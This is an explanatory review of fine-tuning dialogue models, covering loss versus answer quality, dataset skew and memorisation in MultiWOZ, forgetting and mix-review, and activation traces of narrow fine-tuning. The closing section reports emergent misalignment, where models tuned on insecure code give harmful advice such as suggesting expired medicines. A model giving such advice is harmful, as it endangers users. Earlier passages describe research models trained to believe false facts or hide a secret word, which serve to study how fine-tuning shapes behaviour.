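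Their results also cast doubt on some of the safeguards against overfitting. Once the optimiser was corrected, weight decay toward the pretrained weights no longer helped BERT noticeably (69.6% on RTE, against 69.5% without it). It may have worked in earlier experiments because it counteracted the oversized updates. Training on related labelled data still helped. Training on all of MNLI before RTE raised accuracy from 69.5% to 81.8%, although the gain was a point or less on tasks less similar to MNLI.

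### Rising loss and better answers

Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because loss depends on the probability a classifier gives the correct answer. Suppose a classifier gets seven of ten messages right. Early in training, it gives the correct intent a probability of 0.6 in those seven cases and 0.2 in the other three, so its average loss is 0.84. Later, it is more confident, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001. Its average loss is now 2.08, but it still gets seven of ten right.

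In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw something similar in a model that writes answers. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. As training went on, the model's perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, but so did ChatGPT's ratings of the answers it wrote. The researchers therefore ignored perplexity and chose among checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training, by reading each one's answers to 50 prompts. The ones they chose came from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

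*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 4,000 examples. Held-out loss was lowest after epoch 2, at 1.18, and rose to 2.19 by epoch 11, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 3.3 to 8.9. Yet the epoch-11 version did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. It won 29.77% of the comparisons, while the epoch-2 version won 16.5%.

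Both of these results rely on a language model as the judge, and it might simply favor the style that longer training produces. Tests with checkable answers make that an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) studies language-model agents that work through a task in several steps. In 10 of 11 training runs, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the share of questions the agent answered correctly always peaked at epoch 3 or later. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss scored 0.76 points below the last one. On 60 of the mathematics runs, choosing the checkpoint by validation accuracy beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, but was no better than keeping the last checkpoint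 (a difference of 0.01 points). Choosing by loss therefore lowered scores only slightly in these runs, which were also short, at 756 training steps or fewer.

Held-out loss is still useful for some decisions. O'Neill and colleagues, whose eight-epoch models kept their quality while the loss rose, also compared 224 runs that differed mainly in learning rate and batch size. Among runs with the same model, dataset and training method, those with lower loss tended to produce better answers, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would mean that lower loss always went with better answers). The relationship did not hold between model families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but wrote worse answers. A developer can reasonably use loss to choose a learning rate, but should read or score actual replies before deciding how long to train.

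Some developers of conversational systems still use loss to decide when to stop training. The tutoring models in *ConvoLearn* (2026), for instance, trained on teacher-student dialogues for at most five epochs, with early stopping based on held-out loss. This may have ended training before the replies were at their best, but stopping early also limits memorization. Slack and Al Moubayed found that models recite more of their training text as the epochs go by, which neither an exact-match test nor a judge of helpfulness would detect.

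### How few dialogues are enough

LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 single questions and answers, with no conversations. In ten live conversations, Zhou and colleagues rated 45.2% of the model's replies excellent, and 15 of its 42 replies failed. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again with 30 dialogues added to the original examples. On the same opening prompts, 76.1% of replies were excellent, and one of 46 failed. Ten conversations are a small test, but the drop in failures is too large to be chance alone. They conclude that the model had already learned to hold a conversation during pretraining and that the 30 dialogues mostly showed it when to do so.

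In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples left the answers about as good as before. Variety mattered more than quantity. With 2,000 examples each, a model trained on Stack Exchange's mixed questions did better than one trained on wikiHow, where every prompt is a how-to question, though the sources also differ in other ways. If the same holds for conversation, MultiWOZ's 8,438 training dialogues are less useful than their number suggests, because crowd workers wrote them all from similar task templates about one city.

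More recent experiments on dialogue also found quick gains that soon levelled off. *TalkFa* (2026) reports that, on Farsi conversations based on reference texts, a quarter of the training set gave models of every size more than 90% of the improvement they got from all of it. Even with the whole set, the replies remained well short of human quality. The early plateau may partly reflect the scores, which measure similarity to a reference reply.

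In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Pythia models of different sizes, all openly available since 2023, on 10,000 conversations from each of three collections, and asked GPT-4 to rate the replies. Fine-tuning raised the average rating for recognising what the user wants from 1.75 to 7.56 for the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), but only from 1.00 to 1.65 for the smallest (160 million). The smallest model is close in size to the smallest GPT-2, so the disappointing results of the GPT-2 period may partly reflect models too weak to benefit from the dialogues they were trained on. However, GPT-4's ratings for four supposedly different skills rose and fell almost together, so they probably measure general quality more than any one skill.

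One score in the same experiment, groundedness, fell from 0.87 to 0.63 for the largest model. It measures how much a reply draws on background text supplied with the prompt. Part of the fall may be harmless, since models without fine-tuning tend to repeat the prompt, which raises the score. But a train assistant has to take its departure times from a database result, so a developer would want to check that fine-tuning had not made it less likely to do so.

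Larger models do not always overfit more. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, held-out loss rose faster for a model with 1.7 billion parameters than for those with 8 billion. The value of extra data depended more on the task than on the model. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut held-out loss by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task. On each task, the gain was nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

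Style takes the least data to learn. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, Marquardt and Brule (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and two small OpenAI models on machine-written questions and answers, so that their replies would sound natural when a voice assistant read them aloud. With 100 training pairs, most versions answered in a conversational style more than 90% of the time, and using more than 1,000 pairs helped little. Without fine-tuning, the same models usually failed to answer in this style even when the prompt asked for it. The test was narrow, since each exchange had only one turn and a reply counted as conversational if it passed a readability formula that rewards short words and sentences. Fine-tuning also brought the replies closer in meaning to the expected answers, so the new style did not make the content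 worse.

If 100 examples can teach a model the tone a developer wants, they can presumably also teach it an unwanted one. An assistant trained on 100 conversations from the Cambridge tourist desk might well start thanking every traveller for using the TownInfo centre long before its accuracy fell or its held-out loss rose.

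## How does a dataset's bias get into the model, and how is it detected?

MultiWOZ is public, and its dialogue states list the values that visitors asked for. Researchers can therefore count how often Cambridge occurs as a destination, calculate how much a model gains by learning that frequency, and check whether a fine-tuned model has learned it.

### Measuring the skew

Qian and colleagues counted the values of 31 slots. The trains in MultiWOZ have 13 destinations, so an even spread would give each a share of about 8%. Cambridge has about 50%. To compare slots with different numbers of values, they use two measures of unevenness. If a slot has R possible values, and value i makes up a share r_i of the training examples, the normalised Shannon entropy is

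$$\frac{H_1}{H_0}=\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i\log_R\frac{1}{r_i}$$

It equals 1 if all values are equally common and 0 if only one value ever occurs. The normalised min-entropy depends only on the most common value:

$$\frac{H_\infty}{H_0}=\min_i\,\log_R\frac{1}{r_i}$$

(The formula in the paper has "max" here, but only the minimum gives the published figures.)

Suppose Cambridge is the destination in half of the examples and each of the other 12 destinations appears in 1/24 of them. Since log₁₃ 2 is 0.270 and log₁₃ 24 is 1.239, the Shannon entropy is 0.5 × 0.270 + 0.5 × 1.239, or about 0.75, and the min-entropy is 0.27. The published figures are 0.753 and 0.269, so the other 12 destinations must be almost equally common.

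| Slot | Normalised Shannon entropy | Normalised min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Train: day | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Train: destination | 0.753 | 0.269 |
| Restaurant: type of food | 0.638 | 0.377 |
| Hotel: parking | 0.217 | 0.060 |

Types of food are more uneven overall than destinations, but relative to the number of options, the most common food stands out less than Cambridge, the most common destination. Travel days are almost perfectly even. Qian and colleagues suspect that the days were made up at random, while values such as types of food follow real-world frequencies. Some slots hardly vary. When visitors mention hotel internet, they want it in 10,023 cases and don't want it in 326.

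### What a model gains by learning it

Shannon entropy is also the lowest average loss that a model can reach on a slot without reading the conversation. A model that treats all 13 destinations as equally likely has a loss of ln 13, or 2.56, per destination. If it learns the frequencies, its average loss drops to 0.753 × 2.56, or about 1.93. Learning that Cambridge is common therefore lowers the training loss, even if the model learns nothing else about trains.

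A model that reads the conversation can do much better when the traveller names a destination. Otherwise it has only the frequencies to use, and it will give Cambridge a probability of about 50% and each other city about 4%. Most systems that write out the dialogue state pick the most probable word at each step, so they would choose Cambridge every time they had to guess. Cambridge's share would rise from 50% in the data to 100% in those guesses.

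Qian and colleagues observed this in SimpleTOD, which uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the dialogue state. When a user gave Wednesday as the travel day, the system recorded it correctly but also entered Cambridge as the destination, which nobody had mentioned. It should have left the destination slot empty. With the slot filled, the system doesn't need to ask where the traveller wants to go, and its database search leaves out trains to anywhere else.

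Preparing dialogues for training usually makes some values even more frequent. Developers make each turn of a conversation a separate training example, and the dialogue state carries over from turn to turn. In a ten-turn conversation, a restaurant that the visitor names in the first turn appears in ten training examples, while one named in the last appears in only one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, identify this repetition as a cause of memorisation. They suggest training on whole dialogues and recording only the new values at each turn, but did not test this.

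### Why the ordinary test set hides the problem

Nekvinda and Dušek found no new slot-value pairs in MultiWOZ's test set. *CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) found a few, but 98.4% of the hotel names in the test set also occur in the training set, as do 96.8% of the restaurant names and 99.4% of the train destinations. A model that has memorised the list of hotels can therefore fill in nearly every hotel name in the test without learning to copy an unfamiliar one from the conversation.

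The test dialogues in MultiWOZ also combine details much as the training dialogues do. In both sets, when a visitor gives the size of a restaurant party, the accompanying detail is the day or time in about three quarters of cases and the type of food in only about 2%. "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" is an ordinary request, but the test set contains very few like it.

### Replacing the names

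Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal activations, but most tests for bias in dialogue models change the conversation and look at the output. Qian and colleagues replaced names in the test conversations and their labels with unfamiliar ones from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, another collection of conversations with virtual assistants. "Bridge guest house", for instance, became "best western of long beach". In another conversation, the clerk offered the Hotel Kings Cross and the visitor accepted, but the model recorded "a and b guest house", which neither of them had mentioned.

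The paper calls the resulting fall in joint goal accuracy a 29% drop, but it is a drop of 29 percentage points, about half of the model's accuracy. The paper mentions testing several leading models but gives this result for only one, a 400-million-parameter version of BART. BART is a pretrained model that reads a whole conversation and then writes its answer. With results for only one model, the experiment can't show whether some kinds of model rely on memorised names more than others.

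A whole turn counts as wrong if even one slot is wrong, so a 29-point drop also doesn't mean the model got 29% of the names wrong. If a visitor names a hotel in the third turn of a ten-turn conversation and the model never gets it right, eight of the ten turns count as wrong.

CoCo takes a real turn, removes some of the visitor's requests, adds others and replaces the values. A small language model then writes what the visitor would say to make the new requests. Two filters discard any sentence that leaves out a requested detail or adds an unrequested one. Li and colleagues had three people rate 100 turns of each kind. They judged 82% of the sentences with the rarest combinations of requests to be human-like, compared with 87% of the originals. The labels were correct for 96% of the rare-combination sentences and 85% of the originals, so faulty test sentences are unlikely to explain the models'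 failures.

Li and colleagues used these conversations to test three systems that fill slots in different ways. TRADE, which does not use a pretrained language model, generates values and can copy words from the conversation. SimpleTOD generates them with GPT-2. TripPy finds each value in the conversation and copies it. Unseen values from MultiWOZ's own subject matter lowered scores by up to 11.8 points, and values from outside the dataset, such as hotel names from Wikipedia, lowered them by about 10 more. With rare combinations added, TRADE fell from 49.4% to 18.6%, close to the 13.8% it would get from turns in which the visitor asks for nothing new. TripPy, the most robust of the three, still lost 25.8 points. Back-translation, which keeps the values, never lowered scores by more than 2 points.

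### Which models memorise names

Li and colleagues concluded that the three systems were almost equally vulnerable to unseen values, but *Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2021) found a clear difference between types of model. Its toolkit, CheckDST, scrambles the letters of names, so that "Cambridge" becomes "mbadgceir", and rewords what visitors say. It counts an answer as correct only if the model is right both before and after the change. Another score measures the share of predicted names that occur in the conversation.

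| Model | How it fills slots | Original test | Right before and after rewording | Right before and after scrambling | Predicted names found in the scrambled conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | copies from the conversation | 62.3% | 36.2% | 16.5% | 100% |
| ConvBERT-DG | copies from the conversation | 62.0% | 35.9% | 16.2% | 100% |
| BART-DST | writes the value | 52.5% | 43.0% | 9.8% | 75.4% |
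| SOLOIST | writes the value | 54.8% | 44.5% | 10.7% | 81.1% |
| MUPPET-DST | writes the value | 54.9% | 45.4% | 7.8% | 68.4% |

Models that write the value can produce names that aren't in the conversation. After scrambling, 19% to 32% of the names they wrote were absent from it, though some of these were misspelled copies, such as "osjkal" for "osdi jkal", rather than remembered names. Even on the original dialogues, the figure was about 5%.

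Copying models can't invent a name, but they still become biased toward names seen in training. Cho and colleagues looked at 100 scrambled examples per model that an early checkpoint got right and the final one got wrong. In over 80% of the copying models' errors, the final checkpoint left the slot empty. For example, one such model correctly copied "osdi jkal" as a restaurant name after one epoch, but the checkpoint that scored best on ordinary dialogues found no restaurant name.

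The conflict with CoCo may come from the different kinds of names used in the two studies. A model that writes text has to spell out "mbadgceir" piece by piece, which is harder than spelling out a real hotel name from Wikipedia, while a copying model only has to mark where the word begins and ends. Both studies found that no type of model is safe. The copying models' lead on the original test may also come partly from memorisation, since TripPy's published code corrects typos with a list built from the training set.

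The two studies' results on rewording also seem to conflict. TripPy's score fell by at most 2 points in one study and by much more in the other. Back-translation often changes only a few words, but the paraphrases in CheckDST replace 74% of the words.

Cho and colleagues also tested checkpoints throughout training. After the first two epochs, accuracy on ordinary dialogues kept rising, while accuracy on reworded and scrambled ones levelled off or fell. Choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy can therefore favor a model that has overfit to the names in its dataset, although this method works well for questions with a checkable answer.

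### Memorisation and contamination in newer models

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on MultiWOZ, using LoRA because they expected full fine-tuning to overfit. They then had the model generate dialogue states with no conversation as input, and about 14% of the distinct states it produced matched all or part of a state in the training data. One restaurant, the Yippee Noodle Bar, appeared hundreds of times in 10,000 attempts. When they gave the model part of a training state to complete, more than 70% of its 100 most likely completions were correct in the best case.

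These figures probably overstate the memorisation, because a short state such as a train on Friday for two people will match some training dialogue by chance. The Yippee Noodle Bar is stronger evidence. A model given no conversation can only have taken that name from its training, so LoRA evidently did not prevent memorisation.

A model that has never been fine-tuned on MultiWOZ may still have seen it in pretraining, since the dataset has been online since 2018. This contamination would make a high score on the original test hard to interpret. *clem:todd* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) compared results on MultiWOZ goals with results on newly written ones. One language model played the customer and another played the assistant, which had instructions but no fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, made the correct booking for 81% of the MultiWOZ goals, 64% of new goals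 in the same style, and 33% of deliberately absurd goals, such as booking a dragon to London.

Contamination could explain the drop from 81% to 64%, but the new goals may also be harder. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell only from 71% to 64%. The drop on absurd goals is even weaker evidence of contamination. When a customer asked for a table for −2 people, the assistant assumed it was a typo and the simulated customer accepted the correction. The booking no longer matched the original goal, so it counted as a failure, although a human clerk would have made the same correction.

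Pretraining data can be searched only if the developer has published it. *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs* (2024) describes such a search for StarCoder, an open model trained mainly on computer code. The search found no complete labelled dialogues and 42 turns labelled with dialogue states, 19 of them copied word for word from MultiWOZ, which has 71,522 labelled turns. Showing the model some of these fragments as examples lowered its combined score from 35.0 to 33.1, so they gave it no useful knowledge of the task. The search covered only labelled turns, and the result is weak evidence about models trained on far more web text.

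### Labels that contradict each other

A wrong dialogue state may reflect inconsistent labelling rather than bias. In two MultiWOZ conversations, a visitor asks about architecture in the city centre, the clerk suggests All Saints Church, and the visitor asks for more details. One clerk recorded the church in the dialogue state and the other did not. Most of the labels that Qian and colleagues found missing were for details the clerk had mentioned. Clerks generally recorded what the visitor said, but they differed on whether to record their own suggestions.

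No general rule can fit both conversations, so a model can match both labels only by memorizing which one belongs to which dialogue. Inconsistent labels encourage overfitting, but they do not favor any particular name. They also distort test scores, because a model that records the church may lose a point for a sensible answer.

Qian and colleagues corrected the test dialogues by hand and the rest with scripts, changing about 70% of all dialogues. They checked a sample of 200 and found seven mistakes. After retraining, SimpleTOD's joint goal accuracy rose from 53.6% to 62.1% and BART's from 56.0% to 67.4%. Part of the gain came from reasonable answers that had previously been counted as wrong. Accepting near-identical names, such as "huntingdon marriott" and "huntingdon marriott hotel", raised BART's score again, to 72.3%.

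A developer can tell memorised values from labelling errors by checking whether the value marked wrong occurs in the conversation. If the model writes Cambridge when nobody has mentioned it, the model has probably memorised it. If it writes All Saints Church after the clerk has suggested it, the label may be wrong.

### Social bias

Skewed data can also teach a model to treat people differently. In *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to recommend restaurants. They gave it requests that differed in only one detail, such as the name in "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Alice?", and compared the top 20 recommendations.

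The model recommended more places that serve alcohol when the request contained a man's name than when it contained a woman's. It recommended cheaper restaurants when the name was associated with Black Americans than when it was associated with white Americans, and when the request mentioned a mosque rather than a synagogue. None of these details indicates what the customer wants to eat or spend.

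The experiment is only indirect evidence about dialogue data, because Shen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on restaurant reviews. BERT had also learned stereotypes in pretraining, so the bias may come from either stage. A model can acquire preferences that involve no social stereotype in the same way. For example, a film recommender may keep suggesting the titles that came up most often in its training conversations.

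A developer could test the train assistant the same way, by changing the traveller's name or sex, leaving the rest of the request unchanged, and checking whether the assistant offers different trains or asks different questions. The ordinary test set can't reveal this, because it never contains the same request from two different people.

### When the skew is useful

Qian and colleagues left the skewed training data unchanged and look to better models to address the bias, because they think the skew partly reflects the world and helps when data are scarce. For example, an assistant at the Cambridge tourist desk that receives the garbled destination "cambrige" or "camb" does well to favor Cambridge.

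This argument depends on two conditions. First, the frequencies where the assistant is used have to match those in the training data, which is not the case for the foreign railway company in the earlier example. Second, the assistant should use the frequencies to interpret what the traveller said, not to fill in what the traveller left out. Even in Cambridge, an assistant that always fills an empty destination with the city's name would be wrong about half the time, and asking takes only one more turn.

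Reducing the skew also doesn't have to lower accuracy on familiar conversations. Li and colleagues retrained their three systems with CoCo's conversations added to the original training data. TripPy's joint goal accuracy rose from 35.5% to 56.2% on the hardest test and from 61.3% to 62.6% on the original test, where the other two systems also improved. The names in the added conversations did not overlap with those in the hardest test, but CoCo generated the conversations for both, so the 20.7-point gain is probably larger than it would be with real travellers.

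## What else does narrow fine-tuning change, and does mixing in general text prevent it?

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also change a model in ways that have little to do with the dataset's names and phrases. The model can lose facts it learned in pretraining, make less use of the conversation so far, or give harmful advice on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. The simplest remedy is to mix some general text into the training data, and researchers have tested versions of this since 2019.

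### What a news model lost by learning to chat

He and Liu pretrained their model on news by training it to write the next sentence of an article from the earlier ones, which is much like writing the next reply in a conversation. They then fine-tuned it on DailyDialog, on Switchboard, and on Cornell Movie, a set of film scripts with 4.5 million words. On DailyDialog, the gap between training and validation loss widened quickly while the loss on news text rose sharply. A chatbot doesn't need to predict news articles, so they looked for lost abilities that would matter in a conversation.

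They first tested knowledge, using 365 terms from Google's list of trending searches for 2016, such as "iPhone 7". They prompted the models with conversational openings ("please tell me about X") and news-style ones ("here's some news about X"). They scored the answers with BLEU-2, which reflects how many words and word pairs an answer shares with a short reference description. With conversational prompts, the pretrained model scored 0.245. Fine-tuning on DailyDialog cut this to 0.162, and a model trained on the same dialogues without pretraining scored 0.124. By this measure, fine-tuning removed about two thirds of what pretraining had added. The loss looks larger in the paper's main comparison because the pretrained model's score there, 0.347, comes from news-style prompts, while the fine-tuned models' scores come from conversational ones.

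In the second test, they shuffled the words of the conversation so far, or deleted 30% of them at random, and measured how much worse the model then predicted the reply. These changes would not affect a model that ignored the conversation. Shuffling raised perplexity by 110% for the pretrained model, but by only 41% after fine-tuning on DailyDialog and 17% after fine-tuning on Switchboard. Earlier work had linked low sensitivity to context with generic replies.

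Some of that drop may come from a difference in the test text rather than from forgetting. The paper gives one figure for the pretrained model and a separate figure for each dialogue dataset after fine-tuning, so the pretrained figure probably comes from news text. The next sentence of a news article may depend more on exact wording than a reply in small talk does.

### Mix-review

He and Liu's remedy, mix-review, adds a random sample of the pretraining text to every epoch of fine-tuning:

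$$L_{\text{mix-review}}=L_{\text{finetune}}(\text{dialogues};\theta)+\text{mix-ratio}\cdot L_{\text{pretrain}}(\text{news};\theta)$$

The mix ratio sets how many news utterances the model trains on for each dialogue utterance, and the mix decay shrinks that ratio after each epoch. With 100,000 dialogue utterances, a ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the model trains on 400,000 news utterances in the first epoch, 360,000 in the second and 324,000 in the third. The total loss rises if an update improves the dialogue predictions but makes the news predictions much worse, so training favours changes that suit both kinds of text.

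He and Liu tried ratios from 1 to 16 and found that 4 typically worked well. They describe the cost as comparable to standard fine-tuning, which is generous, since the first epoch is then five times as long. These are the results for DailyDialog, with conversational prompts in the knowledge test:

| Model | Test perplexity | Knowledge score (BLEU-2) | Rise in perplexity, words shuffled | Rise in perplexity, 30% of words deleted |
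|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on news, no fine-tuning | – | 0.245 | 110% | 105% |
| Dialogues only, no pretraining | 24.83 | 0.124 | 12% | 28% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 11.54 | 0.162 | 41% | 64% |
| Weight decay toward the pretrained weights | 11.19 | 0.226 | 26% | 46% |
| Mix-review | 11.07 | 0.261 | 60% | 108% |

Perplexity improves by only about 4%, and He and Liu don't consider the difference between mix-review and weight decay significant on this measure. They suspect that predicting single replies from the same narrow dataset reveals little of what a model has retained. So they also asked people to chat with each model for eight turns about a randomly chosen search term, and collected about 600 conversations per model. The average rating for knowledge was 2.82 after standard fine-tuning, 3.18 with weight decay and 3.40 with mix-review. Ratings for consistency and for how engaging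 the model was rose in the same order. This is the paper's best evidence that forgetting makes a chatbot worse in ways its users notice, although the conversations were about news topics, where a model pretrained on news has an advantage.

On DailyDialog, weight decay did worse than standard fine-tuning at keeping the model sensitive to shuffled context. The penalty restricts how far the weights move, which is a poor guide to how far the model's output moves. In He and Liu's two-dimensional maps of their models, the fine-tuned weights lay very close to the pretrained ones, but the output probabilities lay far apart. Mix-review constrains the output directly, and its models stayed nearer to the pretrained ones on the output map. These maps distort distances, so they are only suggestive.

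Mix-review did not restore everything. On Switchboard, shuffling raised perplexity by 19% after mix-review, only slightly more than the 17% after standard fine-tuning. On the film scripts, the mix-review model scored 0.396 for knowledge with conversational prompts, far above the pretrained model. With news-style prompts it scored 0.212, against 0.207 for standard fine-tuning and 0.347 for the pretrained model. Mixing in news evidently helped the model bring up facts in conversation but hardly helped it write about them in the style of that news. The paper does not explain this difference.

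Greater sensitivity to context also had a drawback. When a user wrote "i will kill", the worst of ten replies from the mix-review model was "i will kill you". Models trained only on dialogues are less likely to produce such replies, because their output depends less on what the user writes. He and Liu add that many of the mix-review model's replies were still dull.

Mix-review also requires the original pretraining text. He and Liu had it because they pretrained their model themselves. A developer who downloads a pretrained model usually has to substitute other general text, such as public web pages.

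### Traces of the training subject in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested that substitute on newer models. They first showed how far a narrow subject spreads through a model, using 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had trained on machine-written documents that repeat a set of false facts, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six on a game in which the model hints at a secret word. The last had trained on number lists that gave it a preference for cats.

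Their method compares activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes for each token. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and averaged these differences over all the passages. The passages have no common subject, so any difference that remains after averaging is a shift that occurs in the fine-tuned model regardless of the input text.

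The averaged shift contains information about the training subject. One technique inserts the shift into the network in place of a word's activation and records which tokens the model then predicts. For the cake model, the top predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful". Across the different kinds of models, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. Another technique, steering, adds a scaled-up copy of the shift while the model writes. When the researchers asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a cake-baking method.

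They then had GPT-5 guess the subject of each model's fine-tuning. When it had the traces and could ask the model five questions, GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. A tester who only chats with a narrowly tuned model can therefore easily miss what it was tuned on. This also means the traces often have little visible effect on ordinary replies, so they are a warning sign but don't by themselves show that the model has become worse.

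Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA in the three models where the researchers compared them. GPT-5 could still identify the subject of the fine-tuning in a harder comparison, where they subtracted the activations of the base model, which had no chat training, from those of a chat model fine-tuned on false facts.

### Does the shift help the model?

Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift is a shortcut. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss a little by leaning toward cake all the time, without reading the context. To test this, they removed the shift and measured the loss again. Let δ̄ be the averaged difference, h_base the original model's activation and h_ft the fine-tuned model's activation for the same token. They replaced h_ft with

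$$\tilde h=P\,h_{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h_{\text{ft}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\,T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

P keeps the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The new activation takes its value along δ̄ from the original model and everything else from the fine-tuned one. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and δ̄ pointed along the first. If the original model had (1, 4) and the fine-tuned model had (3, 5), the rest of the fine-tuned network would receive (1, 5).

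They ran the test on versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 fine-tuned on the false-fact documents. Removing the shift raised the loss on those documents in all three, so the shift helps the models predict them. On general web text, removing it lowered the loss for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. For Gemma 3, the loss on web text rose slightly, by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions. Fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the original model's that almost any such replacement disrupted its predictions, so the test is inconclusive for that model.

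Minder and colleagues call the shift a form of overfitting. But a constant bias toward cake would presumably also lower the loss on new documents about cake, and so improve the score on an ordinary test set. It does harm only when the subject is something else. That makes it closer to domain bias, similar to SimpleTOD filling an empty destination with Cambridge.

### Adding web text

If the shift is useful because every document shares a subject, adding documents on other subjects should make it less useful. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 passages of general web text, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. They tracked the traces and scored how far the model's answers agreed with the false facts, since the fine-tuning was meant to produce that agreement.

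Even 4,000 passages reduced the traces substantially. At a 1:1 ratio, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the broad subject, and at 1:2, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than the original model's text. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 at every ratio. Llama 3.2 was affected most. Its traces fell to the original model's level at 1:0.1, but it also agreed less with the false facts. The other two models also learned the facts less well, but the drop was much smaller. Training Qwen3 on fewer documents also weakened both the traces and its learning of the facts.

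The removal test confirmed that the mixed models depended less on the shift. At a 1:2 mixing ratio, removing the shift raised the loss on the false-fact documents about half as much as it did in the unmixed models.

Weaker traces may also be harder to find by comparing activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the models' outputs instead. At each position in a sample of web text, they subtracted the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, then counted how often each token was among those that rose most. This found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every ratio up to 1:2, and it gave GPT-5 more useful clues. A cake model fine-tuned with plenty of web text may therefore still give cake-related words slightly too much probability everywhere.

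For the train assistant, a similar excess for "Cambridge" would matter most when the traveller has named no destination.

The kind of text matters too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, followed the advice to mix but used chat data in equal proportion. The traces shrank only partly, and some of the mixed models wrote worse chat replies and less natural reasoning. Their alternative is to fine-tune without mixing and then average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

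$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

At q = 1 the merged model is the fine-tuned one, and at q = 0 it is the original. With LoRA, merging means multiplying the learned correction by q, so a developer can try several values without further training. Lower values preserve more of the original abilities but lose more of the new behaviour, much as mixing in more general text does. Wang and colleagues found that merging preserved general ability and natural output better than mixing did, but they tested models built for research on hidden behaviour, not dialogue systems.

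### Why broad chat training looks different

Commercial chatbots are also fine-tuned, so it matters whether all fine-tuning leaves the traces that narrow fine-tuning does. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three openly available models and found few traces or none. The only notable exception was at one position in Qwen3, where the tokens judged relevant were Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance". Chat training covers thousands of unrelated requests, and no constant shift would help with all of them. The researchers did not have the original chat training data, so they used a public chat dataset instead.

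They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to a whole field: medical, food or satellite images. The training examples in each dataset resembled one another less than the false-fact documents did. The traces were weak, but GPT-5 could sometimes still name the field. The trace appears to be stronger when the examples have more in common.

A dataset like MultiWOZ probably falls somewhere between the image datasets and the false-fact documents. Its dialogues cover several subjects but share one city, one kind of customer and one role for the assistant. Its training set is also less than a tenth the size of the false-fact sets, which have about 20 million tokens each, and smaller sets left weaker traces. None of the 33 models was trained on task-oriented dialogue, so nobody in this line of work has measured where MultiWOZ falls.

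Fine-tuning on a broad range of subjects doesn't prevent forgetting either. DailyDialog covers many everyday subjects, yet He and Liu found that fine-tuning on it removed knowledge and weakened the use of context. An absence of traces shows only that a model doesn't lean toward one subject, so the model may still have lost facts.

### Harmful advice from a coding dataset

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behavior as well as its vocabulary. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests where every answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after training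 on 6,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. One user who complained of boredom was told to look for expired medicines that would make them woozy. Similar training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on the flawed code also reduced alignment in two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

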